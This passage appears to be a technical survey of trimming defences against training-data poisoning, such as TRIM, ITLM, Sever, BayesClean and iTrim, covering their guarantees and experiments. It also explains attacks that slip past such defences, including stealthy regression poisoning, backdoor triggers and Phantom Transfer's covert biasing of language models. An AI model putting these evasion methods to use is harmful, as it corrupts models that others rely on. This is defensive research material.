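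In most of their experiments, the error after TRIM was less than 1.01 times the error without poisoning. This is much better than the factor of 1.25, but it was measured on particular datasets and attacks, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

### A guarantee for the ITLM loop

The main theorem of Shen and Sanghavi applies to the loop itself. It assumes that there are true parameters $\theta^\star$, here meaning those that generated the clean labels, and bounds the distance to them after each round. In the linear case, clean labels follow $y=x^\top\theta^\star+e$, where $e$ is random noise of typical size σ. The attacker may replace the other labels with anything. If the kept fraction $q$ is below the clean share and each round refits the model fully, then with high probability

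$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\rVert\;\le\;\kappa_t\lVert\theta_t-\theta^\star\rVert+c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma+\frac{c_2\,\xi_t}{n}\,\sigma,\qquad \kappa_t\le\tfrac12.$$

Here $n$ is again the total number of examples, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\xi_t$ grows more slowly than $n$. Without noise, the distance at least halves in every round. With noise, if the last two terms add 0.1 per round and the starting distance is 8, the bound is 4.1 after one round, 2.15 after two and about 0.21 after ten. It never falls below 0.2.

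More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. A false label survives trimming if its residual is no larger than that of some clean example that the loop drops. Noise gives clean examples residuals of about σ, so the attacker can shift many labels by about σ in the same direction. At the same contamination rate, a larger dataset contains more of these labels too. In simulations with 100 parameters and a high noise level, Shen and Sanghavi found that the error stopped falling as the dataset grew.

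Random false labels are easier to handle than chosen ones. When the false labels are random, $\kappa_t$ falls as the estimate improves, because fewer of them happen to lie near an accurate fit. Convergence then speeds up each round until the noise dominates.

The theorem depends on four premises, and each excludes a real kind of failure.

The proof assumes **clean features** because it uses the features to limit how strongly the bad examples that survive trimming can pull on the fit. An attacker who also controls the features can place a point far out, like the one at (10, 0) that misled the loop earlier, and make that pull as strong as they like.

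**Well-conditioned subsets.** Every sufficiently large subset of the examples must have features that vary in all directions, by an amount proportional to $n$. This excludes the eight points at the origin, which contain no information about the slope. Without this assumption, the loop can keep a large, entirely clean majority and still get the parameters wrong.

The theorem requires at least on the order of $d\log d$ examples for a model with $d$ parameters. When there are fewer kept examples than parameters, many models typically fit the current subset perfectly, even if some of its labels are wrong, so the next ranking has little information for identifying the wrong labels.

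The theorem requires the clean share of the data to exceed both $q$ and a threshold that it doesn't specify. If 70% of the data is clean and the loop keeps 80% ($q=0.8$), at least one in eight kept examples is bad, however well the loop ranks them. The threshold comes from the proof's formula for $\kappa_t$, which is $2\sqrt2$ times the largest possible spread of the surviving bad examples, divided by the smallest possible spread of a kept subset. Even if the features were spread perfectly evenly, $\kappa_t\le 1/2$ would require bad examples to make up no more than about 18% of the kept ones. ITLM often works with more corruption than this, but the proof doesn't explain why.

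Shen and Sanghavi extend the theorem to models that apply a known increasing function to the linear prediction, if the function's slope stays between two positive limits. The extended theorem could apply to the final layer of a neural network if all the earlier layers stay fixed. It doesn't cover training every layer, which is what they do in their image experiments with ITLM.

### Bad examples that follow a pattern of their own

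False labels can also agree with one another. Shen and Sanghavi study a dataset that mixes several groups, each with its own true parameters, and ask whether the loop can find those of one chosen group $j$. It needs a kept fraction below that group's share and features that follow a normal distribution. The distance to the group's parameters $\theta^\star_{(j)}$ then obeys the same inequality as before, but with

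$$\kappa_t\le c\,\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\lVert\theta_t-\theta^\star_{(j)}\rVert^2+\sigma^2}}{\min_{k\ne j}\sqrt{\lVert\theta_t-\theta^\star_{(k)}\rVert^2+\sigma^2}},\ \frac{\log n}{n}\right\}.$$

The fraction compares the distance to the chosen group with the distance to the nearest other group. The loop makes progress only if $\kappa_t$ is below 1, so it has to start close enough to the right group. Keeping a smaller share of the examples can make this condition stricter, and noise makes it stricter still.

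For example, suppose 60% of receipts come from shops charging 2 euros a kilogram and 40% from shops charging 5 euros. With $q=0.35$, either group is large enough to fill the subset, so the loop settles at whichever of the two prices it starts near. If an attacker fabricated the 5-euro receipts, the defender needs some other reason to start near 2. An initial fit to all the data will often be closer to the majority's price, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is close enough.

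### Hard thresholding

Three years before ITLM, Bhatia and colleagues analysed nearly the same loop, which they called TORRENT. They call the selection step **hard thresholding**, because it either keeps an example in full or excludes it, and trace the idea to Legendre's 1805 account of least squares, which recommended rejecting equations whose errors were too large.

Their attacker is strong. It sees all the features, the true parameters and the clean labels before choosing which labels to change and by how much. If the clean labels contain no noise, the loop still converges to the exact parameters, provided that

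$$\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\,\Lambda_{\beta}}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}<1.$$

Here β is the trimmed share, $1-q$. The number $\Lambda_\beta$ measures the largest spread in any direction among all subsets containing a share β of the examples, and $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ measures the smallest spread among all subsets of the size the loop keeps. The condition means that no group small enough to be the corrupted one can outweigh the rest.

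For normally distributed features, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the condition holds with high probability if β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%, which is far below the limit of one half. The loop worked despite much more corruption in their simulations, but the corrupted examples and the sizes of the errors were random, whereas the theorem must cover the worst choice an attacker could make.

With noisy labels, exact recovery is no longer possible. Their bound on the final error is proportional to σ and, as in Shen and Sanghavi's theorem, doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

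### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Neither of these error bounds shows that the error falls when the attacker controls less of the data. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) proved a bound that does, in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. Their loop ranks examples by likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. For labels with normally distributed noise, this is the same as ranking by squared residual. The analysis also covers models of counts and of the number of successes in repeated trials.

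The algorithm first removes a share ε of the examples, those with the largest labels in absolute size. It then alternates between keeping the best-fitted $1-2\varepsilon$ of the original number and refitting, until the improvement in a round is very small. In the case of normal noise, the final distance from the true parameters is at most of the order of

$$\sigma\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

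No method can guarantee an error below the order of σε against this attacker, even with unlimited data. So part of the error that remains in Shen and Sanghavi's bound is unavoidable, and the rest comes from a looser analysis.

The table compares the growth rates in units of σ. It leaves out the unknown constants, so the entries are not predicted errors, and the useful comparison is how fast each column falls. The √ε column shows the rate that Awasthi and colleagues derive from the 2020 work on trimming by Pensia and colleagues.

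| ε | Shen and Sanghavi; Bhatia and colleagues | Pensia and colleagues: √ε | Awasthi and colleagues: ε log(1/ε) | Lower limit for any method: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0069 | 0.0010 |

The result requires the loop to reach only an approximate **stationary point**, not the global minimum. At such a point, a small step towards the true parameters would barely improve the fit to the kept examples, because the clean examples pull the estimate towards the truth about as strongly as the remaining bad ones pull it away. The clean pull gets stronger as the estimate moves away from the truth. The bad pull is limited, because the loop keeps a bad example only if it fits at least as well as the clean examples that were dropped, and because its features are genuine. The two pulls can therefore balance only when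 the estimate is near the truth.

This is consistent with the six-point example, where the loop got stuck far away at $w=0.065$, because that example falls outside the theorem's assumptions. There the attacker chose the features and controlled a third of the data, while the theorem assumes genuine features and an ε below some small constant. It also assumes that the features don't have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and that there are on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For 100 parameters and ε = 1%, that is about a million examples, again ignoring constants.

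If features may be corrupt too, Awasthi and colleagues filter them first, as Pensia and colleagues did, and obtain the same error rates. The defender must then know how the clean features vary together, which is hard to learn from contaminated data alone.

Awasthi and colleagues report that Huber regression has a slightly better rate than trimming, $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, under similar assumptions. They also mention that if an attacker has to choose the corruptions without seeing the data, variants of iterative trimming can recover the true parameters as the dataset grows, even at contamination rates approaching 1. Such an attacker can't match the false labels to the features, so the false labels don't consistently fit an alternative model.

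### Sever: scoring examples by their gradients

Another way to handle corrupt features is to change how examples are scored. Sever, published by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues in 2018, fits a model and then computes the gradient of each example's loss, which shows how strongly and in which direction the example pulls on the parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by its gradient's squared deviation from the average along that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring examples, refits and repeats. Sever closely resembles iterative trimming, but it doesn't rank examples by loss, and removed examples don't return.

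For squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the residual multiplied by the features, so a point with a small residual can still have a large gradient if it has high leverage. In the earlier example with one poisoned point at (10, 0), trimming dropped the clean point (4, 4) because it had the larger residual. But the poisoned point has the larger gradient, 23.1 compared with 12.3, so a gradient score identifies it as the outlier instead.

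The advantage doesn't hold in every case. With two poisoned points at (6, 0), each has a gradient of 10.6 after the first fit, while the clean point (4, 4) has a larger one, 11.3. A third of the data is poisoned in this example, and Sever's guarantee applies to small contamination rates.

Sever's guarantee assumes that the gradients of clean examples have a limited spread $s$ in every direction. With enough data, Sever probably ends at parameters where the gradient of the true average loss is at most of the order of $s\sqrt\varepsilon$. The attacker may corrupt both features and labels, and the model need not be linear. If the loss is convex (it has no separate valleys), a small gradient means the loss is close to its minimum. For a neural network, it means only that the model is near a stationary point, which could be a poor one.

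This generality requires more computation. Shen and Sanghavi list Sever among the methods for corrupt inputs and outputs that usually need much more computation than ITLM.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly relaxed the assumptions about the data. *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on learning systems that change over time, summarises a 2025 analysis of least trimmed squares, Huber regression and least absolute deviation. In that analysis, an attacker may corrupt up to εn examples arbitrarily. The clean features must have the same variance in every direction, but they may have heavier tails than Awasthi and colleagues allow.

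Guarantees are harder to prove for curved relationships. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) studies trimmed regression for such models and notes that the argument for filtering the features first is not straightforward to extend, because it relies heavily on the linear structure. Applied work still uses the loop without a guarantee of finding the best solution. For instance, *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) describes the loop's result as an approximate solution of the trimmed problem.

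For neural networks trained in full, Shen and Sanghavi leave open why corrupted examples tend to have higher losses early in training, and when this pattern would not hold.

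## Whether harmful examples are the ones with high loss

Trimming removes the harmful examples only if the model fits them worse than the clean ones, which depends on the data and the attacker's goal. The first experiments, in 2018, supported the assumption that harmful examples fit worse. Since then, researchers have designed poisoned examples to fit well, and trimming has sometimes produced a worse model than no defence.

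### The first experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on datasets of Warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them, and averaged the results over five runs. Their attacker knew the training data and the model, and chose poisoned points to maximise the error of an undefended model. Contamination rates ranged from 4% to 20%. With TRIM, the error was never more than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. For house prices with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, the error was 6.42% lower than that of the clean model.

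The other defences did much worse. For ridge regression on the house data, the attack multiplied the error of the undefended model by 60. RANSAC, which fits the model to random samples and rejects any fit that leaves too many outliers, had 4.66 times the error of the clean model. Huber regression had 3.28 times the error of the undefended model. Huber regression's error had barely risen in the Warfarin test by Müller and colleagues, but only 2% of those records were malicious.

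RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, tries to measure harm directly instead of using loss as a substitute. It trains the model with and without an example, and rejects the example if including it makes predictions on a validation sample too much worse. Its error was still 18% higher than that of the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues explain that RONI can catch a spam message containing every word in the dictionary, because that one message does visible damage. It fails when each poisoned example has only a small effect and the damage comes from all of them together.

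The experimental setup favoured TRIM. It received the true number of poisoned points as an input, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Many of the attacks also started from recorded values at the ends of the allowed range, which tends to produce large residuals.

To test ITLM, Shen and Sanghavi trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels. The errors were random in some runs and systematic in others, where all the mislabelled images of a class had the same wrong label. They set the kept fraction five percentage points below the true clean share, so ITLM kept 55% of the data when 60% was clean. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

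| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | ITLM | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 30%, systematic | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 10%, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 70%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 10%, random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

With 40% systematic errors, ITLM raised accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%, closing about two thirds of the gap to a network trained only on the clean examples. With 70% random errors, it closed less than half of the gap. On the reduced MNIST dataset with 30% random errors, ITLM brought no gain, reaching 91.12% compared with 91.18% for ordinary training.

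ITLM also compared well with other methods of the time. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it reached 86.1% accuracy. The published figure for MentorNet PD, which also needed no trusted examples, was 77.6%, although MentorNet's network was more accurate on clean data. A second version of MentorNet reached 88.7% using 5,000 trusted examples.

The first ranking isn't always informative. When Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing, their measure of digit recovery fell from 80% to 76.8% after one round, then rose to 100% by the fifth.

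Their backdoor test used much less poison. The attacker replaced 5% of the images in one class, or about 0.5% of the dataset, and ITLM discarded 2%, which allowed it to remove four examples for every poisoned one. ITLM cut the success of this watermark attack from about 97% to about 1%, and accuracy on ordinary test images changed by about half a percentage point at most. The defence depended on early stopping, so even in this favourable case high loss identified the poisoned images only for part of the training.

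### Can poison with a low loss do harm?

TRIM keeps any poisoned point that the model fits well. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, because such a point must be close to the legitimate ones and so contributes little to the poisoning. This is reasonable for a single point with ordinary feature values, but many such points can have a large effect together, and each one that trimming keeps takes the place of a clean example.

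The earlier example of ten honest apple receipts and five false ones shows how this can happen. The honest receipts again average 2 euros, with two each at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 euros. The defender keeps ten of the fifteen receipts, which is the correct number.

| Five false receipts at | Fitted price without a defence | Fitted price after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 12 euros | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 euros | 2.33 | 2.80 |

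Trimming undoes all of the crude attack's heavy damage to an undefended model, but it makes the modest attack, which does little damage on its own, more harmful. Under the modest attack, the first fit is 2.33, which is 0.67 away from the false receipts and 1.33 away from the honest receipts at 1 euro. Trimming drops the four cheapest honest receipts and one of the receipts at 3 euros, and the fit rises to 2.70. The next round drops an honest receipt at 2 euros and restores the one at 3 euros, which raises the fit to 2.80, where it stays.

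Random restarts would not help. The final ten receipts have a trimmed loss of 1.10, compared with 5.00 for the ten honest ones, so the wrong answer is the global minimum.

Experiments on filters have given mixed results on how much harm low-loss poison does. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a defender whose sphere and slab filters used the true class centres. The attacker could not shift these filters, so all the poison had to lie inside the region they accept. On two image datasets, none of the attacks raised the test error above 4%, even at a contamination rate of 23%. Except when there was little poison, the trained model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly without getting much worse on the rest. In these cases low-loss poison did very little harm, as Jagielski and colleagues expected.

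The result was different for IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. With the same kind of filter in place, a contamination rate of only 2.9% raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features in the text data, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker more room inside the region the filter accepts. The centres of the two classes were also close together.

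The earlier attack that shifted the class centres and raised the error on handwritten digits to 40% needed a lot of poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could certify that both image datasets were resistant at contamination rates up to about 5%. Poisoned data can distort iterative trimming in a similar way, by shifting the model that ranks the examples.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) came closer to testing trimming itself. One of the filters they attacked fits a model to all the data and then removes the examples with the highest loss, which amounts to a single round of trimming. Their attacks also had to pass filters based on neighbouring examples and on the overall shape of the data. They placed poisoned points close together so that each had similar neighbours and the model would tend to fit the whole group. With 2.9% poison, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and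 the error on the film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. These experiments did not include repeated trimming, in which later rounds might have corrected the first round's mistakes or, as in the receipts example, made them worse.

### Backdoors with unusually low loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that, unlike ITLM, treats very low training loss as a sign of poison. Li and colleagues found that networks learned backdoored images faster than clean ones, so their defence sets aside the roughly 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training. It later trains the network to unlearn the connection between these images and their labels.

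Both observations can be correct. For example, a picture of a bird might have the false label "horse" and a watermark that the network can use to predict that label. The picture has a high loss if the network learns what birds look like first, and a low loss if it learns the watermark first.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows what determines the order. It predicts $ua + vt$, where $a$ is an ordinary feature and $t$ is the trigger. Clean examples have $a=1$, $t=0$ and the label 1. Poisoned examples have $a=1$, $t=5$ and the label −1. Both weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the residual (label minus prediction) by the weight's feature, averages this over the examples, and adds 0.1 times the average to the weight. After five steps, the residuals have the following sizes.

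| Contamination rate | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The model learns the trigger at a speed roughly proportional to $\varepsilon t^2$, which is 0.125 in the first row and 2.5 in the second, compared with about 1 for the ordinary feature. So it learns a rare trigger after the ordinary feature and a common one before it. A fainter trigger also takes longer to learn. With 10% poison, a defender who kept the 90% of examples with the lowest loss would keep every poisoned example and drop only clean ones.

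The published experiments fit this account. Shen and Sanghavi reported that backdoored images had higher loss in a test with 250 watermarked images, about 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues mostly used a contamination rate of 10%. The two groups also used different triggers and networks, so the contamination rate may not fully explain their results.

The example also shows why early stopping matters. At a contamination rate of 0.5%, the poisoned residual is still about 0.6 after 100 steps, but by 500 steps every residual is below 0.005. In real data, small differences between clean examples would then be enough to scramble the ranking. A defender therefore has to choose when to rank the examples and which end of the ranking to treat as suspicious, without knowing how much poison there is or how conspicuous the trigger is.

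### Stealthy attacks on regression

The most thorough test of the assumption for regression is by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They point out that earlier studies assumed an attacker who only wants to do as much damage as possible. A realistic attacker also wants to avoid notice, because a defender who discovers the poisoning may throw away the whole training set. Their attacker therefore maximises

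$$\rho\times\text{damage}\;-\;(1-\rho)\times\text{risk of detection},$$

where ρ is between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it α). The damage is the error of the poisoned model on clean data. The risk depends on how far the poisoned points lie from the predictions of a clean model. It is lowest at about the distance at which honest points typically lie, so a stealthy point looks like ordinary noise. At ρ = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at ρ = 0.1 stealth matters most.

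The attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not the defence. This makes the results more worrying, since an attack designed for a specific defence could be stronger.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. The training sets had between 253 and 9,868 examples, and contamination rates ran from 0% to 45%. They split the data at random instead of by date, so that they would not mistake real change over time for the effect of the attack. For each defence they calculated the gain,

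$$\text{gain}=100\times\frac{\text{error without defence}-\text{error with defence}}{\text{error without defence}}.$$

For example, a defence that raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 has a gain of −25%.

With no defence in place, the attack caused less error when the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection. But this weakened the defences more than it weakened the attack. At ρ = 0.1, most defences, including TRIM and Sever, had a negative gain. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all the datasets except appliances. Even at ρ = 1, some defences helped only at low contamination rates, for instance below 15%, and did harm at higher ones.

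The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. Without a defence, the attack caused a larger error in the networks than in linear regression. On the loan data, the defences also helped the networks less.

Low-loss poison may not have been the only problem. TRIM and Sever take the fraction of data to reject as an input, and the researchers set it to 40% regardless of the true contamination rate. When 10% of the data is poisoned, rejecting 40% discards at least a third of the clean examples. Some of the negative gains may therefore come from rejecting the wrong fraction of the data.

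A separate test on synthetic data removes this doubt. The clean points followed the line $y = 0.8x$ with random noise. TRIM was given the true number of poisoned points but still began to miss some of them at a contamination rate of about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that this much poison pulls the model so close to the poisoned points that the clean points fit no better, or even worse. They leave a closer test of this explanation to future work, but the same thing happens in the receipts example. In another synthetic example, limiting how extreme the poisoned values could be made TRIM reject several clean points and none of the poisoned ones. The resulting line was further from the true line than the one fitted with no defence.

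How much this matters depends on whether attackers can control a quarter of the data. Jagielski and colleagues stopped at 20% because an attacker can usually control only a small share of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets in a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that much training data now comes from sensors and other connected devices. Because only a few suppliers make this equipment, many devices have the same vulnerability, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. Such an attacker can make small changes to many records instead of large changes to a few.

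### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which doesn't require the user to say how much data to reject. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range for each prediction as well as a single value. If μ is the predicted value for an input $x$, the variance around it is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^\top\Sigma\,x.$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data. The second is the uncertainty at that input due to uncertainty in the model's weights, which Σ describes. BayesClean fits this model once to all the data and rejects points that are too far from μ in units of $\sigma_*$. Poisoned points that don't follow the pattern of the clean data increase the estimated noise, which widens the range of accepted values. The number of rejected points therefore depends on the data.

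On the synthetic data, BayesClean could still filter out the poisoned points at contamination rates where TRIM failed. On the four real datasets, it was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and better than most at contamination rates above roughly 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, which compares the training data with a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples.

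BayesClean is less well tested than TRIM. The experiments did not include an attacker who knows how BayesClean works and might be able to exploit the way poison widens the accepted range. BayesClean was also compared with defences that always rejected 40% of the data, which put those defences at a disadvantage when the true poisoning rate was much lower. In the neural network experiments, BayesClean still used a linear model to choose the examples, and gains were sometimes negative.

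The exact rule is also unclear because the written description and the published pseudocode differ. The researchers describe an interval around the predicted value, and in their experiments they rejected everything more than half a standard deviation away. If the noise is normally distributed, that interval contains only about 38% of the clean points. But the pseudocode compares $|y|$ with $|\mu + 0.5\sigma_*|$. For a prediction of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, this accepts every value from −11 to 11.

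### Poisoned world models

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested a filter similar to TRIM on world models, a newer kind of system. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. An agent, such as a simulated robot, can use it to compare possible actions before taking one. Developers may train a world model on a large general dataset, then adapt it with data from the robots that use it. An attacker who can alter that later data can affect the robots' behaviour.

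In the main experiments, the attacker could alter the recorded next state of the environment in 10% of 5,000 steps. The changes were about as large as the model's normal prediction errors. Without a defence, the average total reward fell from 868 to 775 for a simulated walking human and from 637 to 478 for a running dog.

The defence discarded the 20% of steps with the largest prediction errors, twice as many as the attacker had altered. For the walking human, the attack did more damage with this defence than without it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed clean steps and kept altered ones, as in the receipts example, but they did not confirm this. They report the result for only one task.

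Although the defence is called TRIM, it differs from iterative trimming because it ranks the steps by their errors under a fixed reference model and never updates the ranking with a refitted model. This should help the defender, because the reference model predates the attack and the poison cannot influence it. The filter still failed because the attacker had matched the altered steps to that model's normal errors. A clean reference model is therefore not enough if the attacker knows what a normal error looks like.

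More conspicuous poison was easier to detect. Hu and colleagues also tried a detector that adds up prediction errors over a sequence of steps. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it scored 0.864 against a version of the attack that put little weight on stealth, but only 0.509 against the stealthy version (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

### Phantom Transfer

In the attacks described so far, a defender with perfect information could identify the altered examples. This is harder in the attack that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, but other models trained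 on them also came to favour the target.

The attack survived 11 defences that act on the data, one of which was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included filters based on word frequency, several methods that look for outliers in a numerical representation of the text, and a language model that searched for poisoned answers using a full description of the attack. The researchers measured success by asking the model questions such as what its favourite religion was. When the target was Catholicism, GPT-4.1 named it 64% of the time after random removal and 66% after filtering by the informed language model. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced this to 44%.

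One defence did stop the attack for one of the four targets, Stalin, reducing the success rate to 0% on GPT-4.1 Mini. The rates for the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%. The defence was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same targets, which a real defender would not have.

The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, where the trigger was an unusual word.

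None of the 11 defences used iterative trimming or ranked examples by training loss. Trimming could not have worked on the main datasets because every example in them came from the biased model, so any subset would have been entirely poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also made smaller datasets that mixed poisoned and clean answers. The strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. To weaken such an attack, a filter has to remove poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones. The word-frequency and language-model filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones.

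## What trimming costs in data and computation

Even with a perfect ranking, trimming discards clean examples if the kept fraction is too low. If 1% of a 100,000-example dataset is poisoned and the defender keeps 95%, trimming discards 5,000 examples. With a perfect ranking, these include all 1,000 poisoned examples, but the other 4,000 are clean. If the dataset contained no poison, all 5,000 discarded examples would be clean.

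A defender who keeps 99.5% of the dataset discards only 500 examples, which leaves at least 500 poisoned ones however good the ranking is. If the defender keeps a fraction q and a fraction ε is poisoned, trimming with a perfect ranking discards clean examples equal to a share 1 − q − ε of the dataset when that number is positive. When it is negative, its absolute value is the share of the dataset made up of remaining poisoned examples.

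### Keeping too much and keeping too little

Trimming too few examples does more damage than trimming too many. Suppose there are ten honest apple receipts at 2 euros and two false ones at 12. A defender who keeps eleven of the twelve retains one false receipt and gets a fitted price of 2.91 euros, the same as if there had been only one false receipt and no defence. A defender who keeps nine discards both false receipts and one honest one, and still gets exactly 2.00 euros.

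Discarding too many receipts looks safer in this example only because the honest receipts all agree. Suppose instead that all ten receipts are honest, with nine for 2 euros and the one from the airport shop for 9 euros. The average price is 2.70 euros, but a defender who trims the outlier and keeps nine gets 2.00 euros. Collecting more data doesn't help, because trimming a tenth of 1,000 receipts in the same proportions removes every airport receipt and gives 2.00 euros again.

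If the clean data scatters evenly around a single line, the effects of trimming examples above and below it roughly cancel out. This may be why Shen and Sanghavi found that the kept fraction made little difference in their synthetic linear experiments. The fraction mattered more on real data. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to the Warfarin, loan and house price datasets and ran TRIM with assumed poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct and rose when it was too low or too high.

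Shen and Sanghavi also varied the fraction of examples that ITLM kept from their reduced MNIST dataset. The table shows the accuracy when the share of examples discarded was 5, 10 or 15 percentage points higher than the share with wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | No defence | 5 points too many | 10 points too many | 15 points too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 92.35% | 92.68% | 91.10% | 90.62% |
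| 20%, systematic | 89.91% | 91.93% | 90.92% | 89.06% |
| 40%, systematic | 66.69% | 84.98% | 85.91% | 79.80% |
| 70%, random | 80.87% | 84.54% | 80.39% | 68.00% |

With 40% systematic errors, even the worst choice of kept fraction was 13 points better than no defence. With 10% errors, the best choice was a third of a point better, and discarding 10 percentage points too much of the data was 1.25 points worse than not trimming. Shen and Sanghavi conclude that ITLM is not very sensitive to the kept fraction, especially on cleaner data. A poor choice causes only a small drop on cleaner data, but trimming also helps less there, so a small drop is enough to make it harmful.

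ITLM seems to have discarded unusually useful images, since the number of lost images doesn't explain the drop. A network trained on only the correctly labeled images in the dataset with 70% random errors saw just 30% of the images and reached 91.37%. The network in the first row of the table trained on the 75% of images that ITLM chose and reached only 90.62%, though some wrong labels may have survived in that 75%.

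### Estimating the discard rate with iTrim

Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the kept fraction by cross-validation, which means training models with several values and comparing them on data held back from training. Müller and colleagues object that the held-back data will contain poison too. This objection is stronger for deliberate attacks than for random labelling errors. A model that has learned an attacker's poison may also predict the held-back poison well and so score better, whereas with random errors a more accurate model still matches more of the labels.

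iTrim, the method that Müller and colleagues propose instead, uses only the training loss. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a maximum discard rate, the number of rates to try and a threshold. The rates are evenly spaced from zero to the maximum.
2. iTrim runs TRIM at each rate, fits a model to the examples that TRIM keeps, and records its loss on them.
3. It finds the first rate at which the loss differs from the loss at the previous rate by less than the threshold.
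4. It returns the dataset that TRIM produces at that rate.

While poisoned examples remain, raising the discard rate removes some very badly fitted examples, and the loss falls steeply. Once they are gone, raising the rate further removes only clean examples, and the loss falls slowly. A plot of loss against discard rate therefore bends at the rate where the last poisoned examples are removed.

Suppose 1,000 clean examples have an average squared residual of 0.003, and 40 poisoned ones have squared residuals of 0.5. Recorded values run from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the poison doesn't shift the model and the clean residuals follow a normal distribution.

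| Examples discarded | Training loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – |
| 20 | 0.0127 | 0.0094 |
| 40 | 0.0030 | 0.0097 |
| 60 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| 80 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 |

The bend is at 40, the correct number. Müller and colleagues use a threshold of 0.001, and the first fall smaller than this is between 40 and 60. According to their pseudocode, iTrim then picks 60, one step past the bend, and loses 20 clean examples. It can never choose a discard rate of zero, because there is no previous rate to compare it with. In their experiments one step was about 2.7% of the dataset, so a clean dataset of 100,000 examples would lose at least 2,700. TRIM at the maximum rate would lose about 12,300.

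Müller and colleagues tested TRIM and iTrim on 26 datasets with seven types of regression model. Their attack, called Flip, copies the genuine records whose values can move furthest and changes each value to the opposite end of the allowed range. The attacker needs only a sample of similar data and no knowledge of the model. Adding 4% of such records doubled the mean squared error of most models. In the tests of the defences, the true share of poisoned records ranged from 0% to 10%. TRIM was set to 14% throughout, while iTrim searched for the share, up to 14%. Both defences worked, but iTrim did better, especially when the true share was far below TRIM's setting.

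In the Warfarin case, 2% poison had raised the median error by 29%, to 11.07. iTrim lowered it to 8.51, reversing about 99% of the increase. The median share of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) also returned to its original level. iTrim did worst with support vector regression, where the error stayed 3% above its original value.

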